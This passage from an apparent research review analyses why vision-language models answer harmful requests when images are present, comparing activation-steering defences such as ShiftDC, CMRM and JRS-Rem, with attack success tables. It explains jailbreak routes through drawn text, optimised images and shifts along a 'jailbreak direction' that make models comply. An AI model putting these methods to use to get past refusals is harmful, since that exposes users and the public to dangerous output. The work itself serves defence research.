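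For any input, the corrected activation at a single corrected layer has the same value along s as the text version. ShiftDC therefore takes the judgement of harm from the description, not from the image, and keeps the rest of the image's effect.

The correction works best when it starts in the middle layers. Starting at the first layer gave the worst results, possibly because early layers don't yet represent safety along a clear direction. Correcting only the last ten layers left attack success high. The example run in Zou and colleagues' published code corrects layers 10 to 31.

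They compared ShiftDC with a simplified version of ECSO, an earlier defence. This version replaces every image with a description. The attack success rates below are for LLaVA-1.5-7B, averaged over the eight scenarios with clear-cut harm.

| Image | No defence | Description replaces image | ShiftDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated picture | 17.7% | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Drawn words | 52.7% | 13.2% | 9.6% |
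| Both | 53.3% | 18.8% | 10.3% |

The rate on the benchmark's plain-text questions was 22.5%, so generated pictures alone did not make the model less safe on average. Most of the gap between the text and picture rates comes from requests for malware, which the model often answered when they were written as text. Without those requests, the rates are almost equal, at 17.2% for text and 17.5% for pictures. The large failures came from words drawn in the images, so the mere presence of an image does not explain most of the difference.

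Replacing the image with a description brought most of the improvement. This result is equally consistent with the suppression view and the view that refusal responds mainly to words. ShiftDC improved on it and brought attack success below the plain-text rate. On FigStep, a benchmark of harmful instructions shown as text in images, ShiftDC cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's attack success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%.

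The correction had modest drawbacks. It increased LLaVA-1.5-7B's time per reply on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds, mainly because the model had to describe the image first. The model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general visual ability, fell from 30.5 to 30.4. The largest drop on that test was Qwen-VL-7B's, from 40.9 to 39.7. The share of harmless requests that models labelled unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

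The scoring used by Zou and colleagues is a weakness because it counts a reply as safe if it contains any of a list of keywords, including "However", "avoid" and "illegal". A reply that gives full instructions and adds that the activity is illegal would count as safe. Some of the measured improvement could therefore come from an increase in warnings.

### Refusal signals that arrive late

An image could also affect when the signal for refusal appears. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, looked for it layer by layer. A language model has an unembedding matrix, which converts the last layer's vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues applied this matrix to every layer at the last input token. They then compared the scores with a vector r that has a 1 for each of 20 tokens linked to refusal, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "warning", and a 0 for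 everything else:

F(layer) = cos(word scores at that layer, r)

Direct harmful requests gave a strong signal, both as text alone and with a matching generated picture. Requests with a disguised aim gave a weaker signal that peaked in a later layer, and the peak came even later with a generated picture. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak was late.

The refusal signal thus stayed strong when a picture accompanied a plainly worded request, which counts against the idea that images suppress refusal in general. According to Jiang and colleagues, the signal is delayed because the model must first combine the picture with the words to work out what the user is asking. If so, the signal starts late because the model needs more layers to find the harm, not because the image suppresses a signal that is already there.

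The measure is also less certain in early layers. The unembedding matrix is fitted to the last layer, so an earlier layer could carry a refusal signal in a form that doesn't yet resemble refusal words. As a causal check, Jiang and colleagues scaled up the weights of the layers with the strongest signal, layers 16 to 29 in LLaVA-1.6-7B. Refusals of harmless requests containing alarming words rose from 33 to 47 when the weights were scaled up by 10%, and to 49 at 20%. This shows that those layers influence refusal, but the experiment didn't compare them with other layers or test whether the delay causes attacks to succeed.

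*SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a delay in the model's safety response during a reply. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B answered harmful requests, safety-related words clustered at the beginning and end of their answers, with few in the middle. In a typical failure, the model gives the harmful steps and then ends by warning that they are illegal. When an attacker supplied the opening words of a compliant answer, the safety-related words moved further towards the end.

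They also compared the model's internal states on 600 paired prompts, with similar text but different pictures, one harmful and one benign. Harmful and benign states were distinguishable when the reply began but became hard to tell apart midway through. To restore the difference, Tang and colleagues trained a "soft prompt", four vectors inserted into the reply as if they were words. Every 16 tokens, the system tries adding these vectors and runs a classifier that separates harmful states from benign ones. It keeps the vectors only if the classifier detects harm.

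The defence reduced the average attack success rate from 76.1% to 5.0% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and from 50.0% to 4.7% in Qwen2-VL-7B, across three benchmarks and three types of optimised attack. LLaVA's score on MM-Vet hardly changed, but it refused 3.7% of that test's harmless questions, up from 2.3%. Each check also requires extra computation.

An image could delay the refusal signal without weakening it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signal for a text request is 0.4 in the middle layers and 0.3 in the late ones, and that adding an image changes these to 0.1 and 0.4. A study that looked only at the middle layers would report suppression, even though the signal reaches the same peak. The delay could still matter if too few layers remain to turn the signal into a refusal. Jiang and colleagues report a signal that is both later and weaker for disguised requests, so their results support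 some suppression as well as delay. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites a similar finding by Wang and colleagues, that the refusal vector shrinks sharply in the middle layers when image and text conflict.

The delay that Tang and colleagues found is less closely related to the suppression hypothesis. In their paired prompts, the model distinguishes harmful pictures from benign ones at the start of the reply, when it would normally refuse, but loses the distinction later. The opening of an answer can be supplied without an image, so the pattern may be a general feature of text generation.

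### Whether a text-trained boundary can judge images

Zou and colleagues' argument depends on a boundary learned from text having the same meaning when an image is present. Suppose harmful text sits at −3 along the safety direction, harmless text at +3 and the boundary at 0. If adding any image shifts the input by +4, harmful inputs move to +1 and harmless ones to +7. A classifier using the text boundary would label both safe, even though they are still 6 apart.

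Whether the model makes the same mistake depends on how its later layers use this direction. If they apply the fixed cut-off that works for text, the model will treat the harmful request as benign, and the suppression view is right even though the model has lost no information about harm. If they adjust for the image, only the researchers' classifier is wrong.

In Zou and colleagues' data, images seem to do more than shift every input by the same amount. Their best evidence is the classifier they trained on image inputs. After a uniform shift, a new boundary would separate harmful from harmless inputs as well as before, but the new boundary reached only about 65%.

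That result may depend on the data. Wei, Li and colleagues (*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, 2026) object that moving the harm from text to image also changes the wording, so the effect of the image can't be separated from the effect of the wording. They add that a picture can convey a weapon much more easily than fraud or a violation of privacy. Some of the harmful inputs may have looked harmless because the picture didn't make the harm clear.

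Wei and colleagues kept the text explicitly harmful and found that classifiers could separate benign, refused and answered inputs almost perfectly in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They therefore proposed a separate jailbreak state. Explicit text makes the inputs easier to separate, since the words alone reveal the harm. Tang and colleagues' paired prompts are a fairer comparison because the text is similar and the pictures differ. With those prompts, the states were still separable at the start of LLaVA-1.5-7B's reply, although Zou and colleagues found them mixed in that model and one other.

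Jiang and colleagues' refusal signal also persists when images are added. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it ranked a random MM-SafetyBench attack above a random MM-Vet question 99.7% of the time. The two benchmarks differ in format as well as harmfulness, so the figure probably overstates how well the signal identifies harm.

Newer models provide a more direct test. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, took refusal directions from text and applied them to safe and unsafe images in Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and InternVL3.5-8B. They measured separation as

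separation = (mean cosine of unsafe images with the refusal direction) − (mean cosine of safe images with it)

In the raw activations this was low in all three models. In Gemma, the activations for both safe and unsafe images pointed strongly towards refusal, the opposite of what Zou and colleagues found. D'Incà and colleagues then averaged the activations for randomly coloured images with no content and subtracted this average from every activation. This moved the activations for unsafe images towards those for text requests that the model refused, and the activations for safe images towards those for text requests that it answered. The raw activations therefore contained information about harm, but an offset shared by all images hid it.

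D'Incà and colleagues compare the activation with the refusal direction, whereas Zou and colleagues compare the change in activation from a text version. The tasks also differ, since D'Incà and colleagues asked the models only to describe pictures. Still, Gemma refused only 18.2% of the unsafe images and 0.1% of the safe ones, although both aligned strongly with the refusal direction. An image's position relative to a text-based direction is therefore a poor guide to whether this model will refuse.

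The evidence for the direction of the shift in LLaVA is stronger. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) measured the shift at three layers in each of five models, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, by comparing the same prompts with and without an image. In all 15 cases, the shift pointed partly along the text-based direction from refusal to compliance, with an average cosine of 0.35. Harmless images and attack images moved activations in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between their average shifts.

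A cosine of 0.35 means that only about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction. Yin and colleagues also tested only prompts that the model refused as text, so an image could lower refusal but not raise it. This excludes cases like those in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, where an image makes some models stricter. Yin and colleagues report a 0.003% chance of all the signs agreeing by luck, but that figure treats the 15 cases as independent, even though they include three layers from each model. Counting the five models instead gives a chance of about 3%.

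### From correlation to cause

The link between the shift and attack success has a simpler explanation than altered perception. Zou and colleagues read activations at the last input token, just before the reply begins, when the model may already be set to refuse or answer. Their safety direction contrasts text the model tends to refuse with text it answers. Inputs the model is about to answer will probably resemble answered text regardless of why it answers them, so the cosines of 0.7 and 0.2 are also compatible with all the rival explanations.

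Zou and colleagues' test of AdaShield, a defence that adds an instruction to inspect the image and refuse unsafe requests, strengthens this doubt. In most layers, the instruction moved activations towards the unsafe side for both harmful and harmless inputs. They give this as the reason such instructions cause needless refusals. The instruction doesn't make a harmless request any more harmful, so the safety direction seems to track the model's readiness to refuse at least as much as perceived harm.

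A different check favours their reading. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about whether a request was harmful. The models answered less accurately with images than with text, and ShiftDC raised their accuracy to about the text level. This check tests recognition separately from refusal, so it is better evidence of altered perception than the cosines are. Still, ShiftDC takes the position along s from a written description, so it may have supplied a recognition of harm that the model never formed from the picture, rather than reversing whatever lowered the accuracy.

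Directions derived from classifiers can also have no causal effect on a model's behaviour. *Compositional Unalignment* cites Roy and colleagues, who found this for probe-derived directions in studies of hallucination, refusal and visual perception. The same objection applies to Zou and colleagues' finding that their classifier labelled 70% of harmful inputs safe, because a classifier's output is not evidence that the model uses the same information. It doesn't apply directly to ShiftDC, because they compute s from a difference of averages and the method does change behaviour.

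Yin and colleagues include a control that Zou and colleagues lack, a random direction of the same size. At layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, images had reduced refusals to 15.9% of prompts that the model always refused as text. Subtracting the average image-induced shift raised this to 61.9%, while subtracting a random direction left it at 15.9%. The average shift did better than the random direction in 13 of the 15 cases. The effect is therefore specific to the shift, though Yin and colleagues subtracted the whole shift and not only its safety-related part. (They also tested a direction they call "ShiftDC-like", the difference between the shifts from attack images and harmless images, but this is not the direction that Zou and colleagues use.)

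Much of this effect may be a change in how the models word their refusals. Yin and colleagues counted refusal phrases at the start of each reply and found that subtracting the shift raised refusal by an average of 41 percentage points. When they used Llama-3.1-8B to judge the replies instead, the average rise was only 8 points, because it had already classified 81% to 95% of the replies with images as refusals before the subtraction. The judge and the phrase list often disagreed, and the judge may label too many replies as refusals. If it is even roughly right, the models usually still refused when given images, but without opening with a stock phrase.

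An experiment by Tang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether making a request look harmful inside the model is enough to bring refusal back. They trained their classifier on text alone, then trained a soft prompt only to make the classifier label the model's internal states correctly as harmful or benign. This was not enough in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where average attack success fell only from 78.4% to 74.7%. Training the prompt only to produce suitable replies reduced it to 19.7%, and combining both aims reduced it to 6.2%. Tang and colleagues suspect that the first prompt produced the right classifier labels without teaching the model to refuse.

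## The view that images displace the model's state without hiding the harm

The failure of that soft prompt suggests that a VLM can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Several groups explain the effect of images this way. They agree with Zou and colleagues that an image moves the model's activations, but not that this makes a harmful request look harmless to the model. In one version of their view, the activations leave the region that text inputs occupy, and refusal learned from text becomes unreliable there. In another, the activations enter a distinct "jailbreak state", in which the model still represents the request as harmful but doesn't refuse it.

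### Activations outside the region of text

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, compared text and image inputs in LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, a similar model. Their main test set, VLSafe, pairs 1,110 harmful requests with harmless pictures, and the text states each request in full. They ran the requests with the original picture, with a blank image, with a noisy picture, with a caption instead of the picture, and as text alone. They used Llama-3.1-8B to classify the replies as safe or unsafe.

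| Model | Original picture | Blank image | Noisy picture | Caption | Text alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.5% | 56.9% | 57.2% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.8% | 38.5% | 32.9% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.1% | 52.4% | 55.3% | 5.3% | 4.1% |

A blank image led to about as many unsafe replies as a real one, so these failures depend little on what the images show. Adding an image had a smaller effect on 330 prompts written to get around safety training. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 21.5% of these prompts with an image and 12.7% without one.

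Liu and colleagues plotted the last layer's activations at the last input token along the two directions in which they varied most. Inputs with images formed one group and text inputs another. This is weak evidence about safety, because a model has to represent pictures to answer questions about them, so the groups would separate even if the difference had no effect on refusal.

Their correction, CMRM, is a more direct test. It treats the shift from a blank image as a pure disturbance and reverses it. With h for the activation at the last input token, the corrected activation is

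h(text, image) + α × (h(text) − h(text, blank image))

In an invented two-dimensional example, the text alone gives an activation of (−3, 1), the text with a blank image gives (0, 5), and the text with the real picture gives (1, 6). With α = 1, the corrected activation is (−2, 2), which is close to the text-only activation but preserves the difference of (1, 1) between the real picture and the blank image.

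Liu and colleagues applied this at every layer. Computing the shift separately for each request cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate on VLSafe from 61.53% to 3.15%, and using one average direction for the whole dataset cut it to 5.41%. The per-request version lowered the model's scores by about two points on each of two general tests, ScienceQA and LLaVA-Bench.

Some of the improvement may come from confused replies rather than refusals. Liu and colleagues print several replies to a question about injuring people with skis. With separate shifts and α = 0.7, the model declined and explained why. At α = 1.0, the strength used for the main results, it replied that it was not sure what the user meant. A judge that checks only for unsafe content would count both replies as safe.

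Wei and colleagues later tested CMRM and found much larger drops in capability. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 32.1 to 15.3 on MM-Vet and from 64.0 to 45.2 on ScienceQA. The safety gain was also smaller. On HADES, a set of 750 harmful requests with images, attack success fell only from 84.9% to 74.5%. The tests differ, and implementation details may too, but the result casts doubt on the idea that reversing a blank image's effect restores a normally working model.

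Even if CMRM clearly restored refusal, that would not show why the model had failed to refuse. CMRM reverses the whole shift in the model's state relative to a blank image, including any movement along the refusal direction. The failure could have come from the state leaving the region that text inputs occupy, or simply from a weaker refusal signal.

### Text-trained probes and a push towards refusal

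Li, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation Revision*, tested whether safety information learned from text carries over to images. They trained a small classifier on the output of each attention head in LLaVA-1.5-7B to tell safe from unsafe text instructions. On a second text dataset, the classifiers for about 85% of the heads were still more than 80% accurate. On inputs with images, accuracy fell to chance for almost every head.

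This is consistent with both displacement and the benign-pattern view. A classifier scores about 50% on a balanced test whether it labels every input safe or labels inputs at random. Zou and colleagues' classifier mostly erred by labeling unsafe inputs safe, but Li, Geng and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show what kind of errors their classifier made.

Their defence adds a vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes its reply:

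new activation = old activation + α × r

The vector r is the difference between the average activations for refusals and for harmful replies to the same 200 harmful requests with images. The best version changed about 70% of the attention heads in layer 19. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced attack success from 70.0% to 22.5% on SafeBench and from 76.5% to 23.1% on MM-SafetyBench. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 70.8% to 63.7%, while accuracy on GQA, another test of visual question answering, hardly changed. Pushing too strongly in the last layer made the model refuse safe questions.

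A push towards refusal should increase refusal whatever caused the failure, so the overall success is weak evidence for displacement. It is more informative that attack success on SafeBench fell only to 41.2% when Li, Geng and colleagues took r from text requests and replies. This suggests that safety directions from text transfer only partly to image inputs, as the displacement view predicts. However, the text and image examples came from different datasets, which could explain some of the gap. The scoring is also rough, because it uses Perspective API, which rates toxicity and may miss harmful instructions that are politely worded.

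### A separate jailbreak state

Wei and colleagues agree that the image moves the model's state, but argue that only part of the movement matters. They took 7,290 requests that paired an image with plainly harmful text, and divided them by whether the model refused. They added 3,000 harmless questions about pictures from LLaVA's training data.

At layer 19 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the direction of greatest variation separated harmless inputs from harmful ones, including the harmful requests that the model answered. The next direction separated refused requests from answered ones. If images made harmful requests look benign, the answered ones should have been close to the harmless inputs, but they were not. The split between refused and answered requests is more reliable, because both groups came from the same datasets. The harmless inputs came from training data and had different kinds of pictures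 from the harmful requests, so their separation is less conclusive.

Wei and colleagues also found warnings in many of the harmful replies, which they take as a sign that the model had recognised the harm. Some of these replies say that the activity is illegal. But the list of warning phrases also includes "please note that" and "it is important to note", which are common in harmless advice. Counting the same phrases in answers to harmless questions would show how often the model uses them when there is no harm to recognise.

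To isolate the part of the shift that leads to an answer, they define a jailbreak direction d in each layer:

d = (mean of h over answered harmful inputs − mean of h over refused harmful inputs), scaled to length 1

The jailbreak-related shift of an input is how far the image moves it along d:

s = (h(text, image) − h(text)) · d

In the middle and deep layers, s was larger for answered requests than for refused ones, and close to zero for harmless questions. Some of this follows from the definition, since d points from refused to answered requests, but the pattern also held on datasets not used to compute d. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, s and attack success both rose as the researchers removed noise from harmful pictures, and both were higher when the picture was more closely related to the text.

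The defence, JRS-Rem, subtracts s × d from the activation at the last input token, but only if the cosine between the whole shift and d exceeds 0.2. Wei and colleagues computed d using 50 answered and 50 refused requests from HADES and left those requests out of the tests. They counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judges did. The table shows the success rates of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B.

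| Harmful content | Test set | No defence | JRS-Rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text, with a related picture and drawn words | HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% |
| The same | MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% |
| The same | RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% |
| Only in the image | HADES | 67.0% | 35.3% |
| Only in the image | MM-SafetyBench | 67.2% | 19.1% |
| In the text, with an optimised image | HADES | 76.1% | 11.3% |

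The causal evidence is stronger than for CMRM. Removing half of the jailbreak-related shift cut attack success on HADES to 46.2%, and removing all of it cut success to 12.4%. Removing an equally long component along a random direction left success at 84.2%. In the reverse test, the researchers added a shift along d to harmful requests that the model had refused. Depending on the strength of the shift, 67.7% to 80.1% of these requests then got harmful answers, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

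The direction seems to reflect more than the topics the model happens to refuse. Wei and colleagues computed it separately from each of five kinds of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and each version worked about as well as the original on the other four. Directions computed from the other two datasets also worked on HADES.

ShiftDC, Zou and colleagues' correction, did less well in the same tests. It reduced attack success from 84.9% to just 72.9% on HADES, and from 67.2% to 38.3% on MM-SafetyBench when the harmful content was only in the image. Zou and colleagues had reported a much larger drop on MM-SafetyBench, but with fewer scenarios and more lenient scoring. ShiftDC's weaker results suggest that the text-based safety direction misses part of what separates an answer from a refusal when an image is present.

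JRS-Rem lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's score by half a point on MM-Vet and not at all on ScienceQA. The effect was small mainly because harmless inputs rarely reach the threshold. These benchmarks don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous, which models are most likely to refuse needlessly. Newer models also need less correction. Qwen3-VL-8B gave harmful answers to only 2.4% of the HADES requests without a defence, and JRS-Rem reduced this to 0.9%.

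The jailbreak direction, d, is closer to suppression than its name suggests. Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction runs from harmless to harmful requests, while d runs from refused harmful requests to answered ones. Reversed, d is a refusal direction with the harmfulness of the request held roughly constant. An image that moves a request along d therefore weakens the model's tendency to refuse it, which is close to the first claim of the suppression hypothesis. This also explains why harmless questions barely move along d, since the model had no tendency to refuse them. Wei and colleagues' results mainly contradict the hypothesis's second claim, that the resulting activity resembles the activity for a benign request.

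### Harm and refusal as separate signals in text models

It is easier to study in text whether a model can register harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. The model has processed the full instruction at both positions, but it refuses far less often when the fixed tokens are removed, which suggests that the decision to refuse forms at those tokens.

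Zhao, Huang and colleagues first located the clusters for refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to the answered harmless ones at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The first position therefore reflected whether the request was harmful, and the second whether the model would refuse it. In Llama 2, the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

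Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make the model refuse, so the researchers needed a test that would separate their effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction may promote words of refusal, including "No", without changing how the model judges the request. This is a simpler explanation than that the direction makes the model judge bomb-making harmless. In a discussion of the work, the researchers accept that what they call refusal may be this shallow.

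Text attacks can weaken a model's refusal signal, its harm signal or both. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Asking the model to play a role weakened the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. Rewriting the request to seem innocent did the reverse, and disguising it as code weakened both signals, bringing them close to their levels for benign prompts. The harm signal returned while the model was writing its answer, strongly for the first two attacks and more weakly for the third. A warning late in a reply is therefore poor evidence that the model detected the harm before it began to answer. There is also no reason to expect every kind of image to act on the same signal.

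The separation has held up, but the harm signal is difficult to read. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, confirmed in 15 text models that activations at the end of the instruction are largely independent of each model's own decision to refuse. On reworded requests, however, Zhao, Huang and colleagues' harm detector did worse than a simple word-count classifier in every model. Better probes only matched classifiers that used only the text. Activations just before the reply identified 44% of harmful requests, while the models refused 32% at the same false-alarm rate, but this gain followed each model's own tendency to refuse.

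These results make the VLM studies harder to interpret, because Liu, Li, Wei, Zou and their colleagues all read the model's state at the last input token. The text studies find that the state there mostly reflects the model's upcoming decision.

### What a VLM understands, and in which layers

In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) looked for a mismatch between the layers that control refusal and the layers that process the input's meaning in LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2-7B and Qwen-VL-7B. To find attention heads important for safety, they removed heads one at a time and measured the effect on the last layer's activations for 100 harmful inputs that the model had refused. They excluded heads whose removal had as much effect on harmless inputs. The remaining heads were mostly in the early layers. Switching off the top five raised attack success on previously refused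 inputs by 59 percentage points in LLaVA and 67 in MiniGPT-v2.

In two-dimensional plots of MiniGPT-v2's activations, harmful and harmless inputs overlapped in the early layers, separated only around layer 15 and overlapped again near the end. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model judges safety before it has understood the input, and that its later understanding doesn't affect the reply.

The second overlap probably comes from the plotting method, which compresses thousands of dimensions into two. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the model's final output scores for the first token of the reply, using only ten examples. When harmful and harmless inputs both combined a picture with drawn words, the probe was right 98.6% of the time for MiniGPT-v2, 97.0% for LLaVA and 94.6% for Qwen-VL. The final output scores therefore still contained information about harm. On VLGuard,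 a more varied set of images, the probe for MiniGPT-v2 reached only 70.9%.

Their defence copies information from the middle layers back to an earlier one. With f for the activation at a later layer and e for the activation at an earlier one, it replaces e with its projection onto f:

new e = ((e · f) / (f · f)) × f

In LLaVA, f comes from layer 15 and e from layer 13. A linear probe then classifies the output, and the system refuses if the probe detects harm. LLaVA's attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench fell from 97.9% to 0.6%, and its MM-Vet score fell from 21.1 to 20.3. The probe triggers the refusal, so these results show that harm is easy to detect from the model's activations, but they don't show that the model's own refusal has recovered.

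### What the two kinds of probe should show

If harm and refusal are separate signals, the competing views make different predictions about them when an image causes the model to answer a harmful request.

| View | Harmfulness probe | Refusal probe |
|---|---|---|
| The request looks benign | Low, even for a probe trained on image inputs | Low, because the model finds nothing to refuse |
| The state leaves the region of text | Unreliable if trained on text, accurate if trained on image inputs | Unreliable, and not always lower |
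| The model enters a jailbreak state | High | Low, although the model has registered the harm |

The benign-pattern view and the jailbreak state both predict a low refusal signal, so the harmfulness probe is needed to tell them apart. The refusal signal often falls. Yin and colleagues measured shifts in five models, all of which pointed partly towards compliance. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, the signal at the last input token moved in the same direction as refusal in three of five models.

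When the text of a request is plainly harmful, the evidence suggests that the harm signal survives when an image is added, although Wei and colleagues' classifiers may have relied partly on the words alone. Similarly, *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that 62 of 200 harmful prompts registered as dangerous at layer 20 but still led to a harmful answer.

When the harm is only in the image, the results conflict. Zou and colleagues' probe reached only about 65% accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B, even after training on image inputs, whereas Wang and colleagues' probe reached 97.0% on the same model. Some of Zou and colleagues' inputs had only a generated picture, which may not have made the harm clear. All of Wang and colleagues' matched inputs included words drawn in the image that named the harm. The model may therefore register harm it can read in a picture but miss harm it has to infer from a scene.

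*V-DEAL* (2026) measured how closely the activations of six models aligned with refusal. A harmful video with a harmless question produced more alignment than a harmless text question, but usually less than a harmful text question. *V-DEAL* attributes this to the models recognising the risk but failing to turn that recognition into refusal, although the same pattern would appear if they only partly recognised the risk.

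Zou and colleagues asked a yes-or-no question about harm, which doesn't rely on a probe. The results support the benign-pattern view for harm shown only in pictures. Asking the same question about requests with plainly harmful text, with and without an image, would test the jailbreak state directly. If the model still classifies a request as harmful when it would go on to answer it, the image has weakened refusal without hiding the harm.

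## The view that refusal reads text and has no matching route for harm in pictures

On this view, vision-language models answer requests whose harm is in a picture because their safety neurons respond only to harmful words. The neurons would stay inactive because pictures have no working connection to refusal, not because the image suppressed them.

Xu, Pang and colleagues gave an early version of this account in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024). They collected 20,531 pictures of things such as guns, blood and cigarettes, and had a VLM write a caption for each. They then asked three VLMs to describe the harmful content of either the picture or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided a harmful reply for 86.9% of the gun captions but only 5.7% of the gun pictures. The language model it was built from scored 86.4% on the captions, so adding vision had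 preserved refusal of text but not extended it to pictures.

To find where the two cases diverge, Xu, Pang and colleagues located the layers where apology words such as "sorry" begin to rise fastest among the model's predictions. At those layers, the activations for a picture and its caption were not very similar. Adding the caption's average activation to every image token there increased refusal. This shows that the text mechanism still works when an image is present. But the added activation came from harmful text, so the result doesn't show that the model had got the same information from the picture.

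### Eight image conditions and three queries

Li and colleagues tested the idea on ten newer models. They combined each of their 472 harmful requests with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, a harmless photograph, a related harmful picture, and the request drawn as words in three styles. With each condition, they typed the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, or a neutral instruction to list the steps of the activity in the image. This made 24 combinations per request and about 11,300 replies per model. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

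| Model | Harmful request, no image | Harmful request, harmful picture | Harmless question, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, harmful picture | Neutral instruction, drawn words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 18.6% | 62.1% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 41.6% | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.1% | 25.4% | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.5% | 5.5% | 57.8% | 89.2% |
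| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 99.5% | 17.4% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 67.8% | 3.5% | 10.4% | 61.7% |

Li and colleagues conclude that refusal depends primarily on the typed query, not the image. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* disputes this because an image with no content changed refusal in most of the model settings tested. The lack of a route for harm in pictures also can't explain two exceptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused less often with a harmful picture, even though the text still stated the whole request, and Qwen3-VL-2B refused more often with every kind of image, at rates between 88.1% and 99.3%.

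The first two queries are a weak test of whether models respond to harm in pictures. A model with perfect judgement would refuse a typed harmful request whatever the image showed, and would answer an unrelated harmless question even when it came with a disturbing picture, so this model, too, would appear to depend on the text alone.

In many models, refusals of harmless questions also have little to do with harm in the picture. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of these questions with a harmful picture and 18.4% with a harmless photograph. Gemma-4-31B refused slightly more often with the harmless photograph than with the harmful picture. A picture unrelated to the question may simply have confused the models. Qwen3-VL-32B showed the clearest response to the harm itself, refusing 8.8% of the questions with a harmless photograph and 24.8% with a harmful picture.

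The neutral instruction is the better test, because the harm is only in the image. With it, four of the ten models refused 88% to 94% of the harmful pictures, so something in these models connects harm in a picture with refusal. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 10.4%. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models refused the same instruction with a harmless photograph, so some of these refusals may not be responses to harm either.

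Li and colleagues started with 1,873 harmful requests, removed the lower-quality ones, and kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. This selection guarantees a high refusal rate without an image, so a change to any other condition could lower the rate even if images had no particular effect on safety. The results also can't show how an image affects requests that a model refuses only some of the time, where a small effect in either direction would matter most.

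### Switching off text neurons and visual neurons

Li and colleagues searched for safety neurons using pictures and confirmed only 0 to 9 per model, compared with 48 to 130 using typed requests, even though the picture search covered one more type of component. They then ablated each set of neurons and measured the change in refusal in percentage points. The figures for typed requests are averages over all eight image conditions.

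| Model | Typed harmful request, text neurons off | Typed harmful request, visual neurons off | Harmful picture with neutral instruction, text neurons off | Harmful picture with neutral instruction, visual neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −72.0 | +6.4 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | −87.0 | −0.8 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −11.1 | +1.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | −27.0 | +0.6 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
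| Qwen3.5-9B | −8.0 | −0.6 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −26.7 | none found | −26.4 | none found |
| Average of all models tested | −43 | about +1 | −20 | +5 |

The visual neurons don't behave like a mechanism for refusing harmful pictures. Switching them off increased refusal of these pictures in six of the eight models that had visual neurons and reduced it in the other two. Their effects were also much larger on held-out pictures from the set used to find them than on new pictures. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a single visual neuron accounted for 40 points of refusal on the held-out pictures and none on the new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that such neurons respond to surface features of the original set rather than to harm in general.

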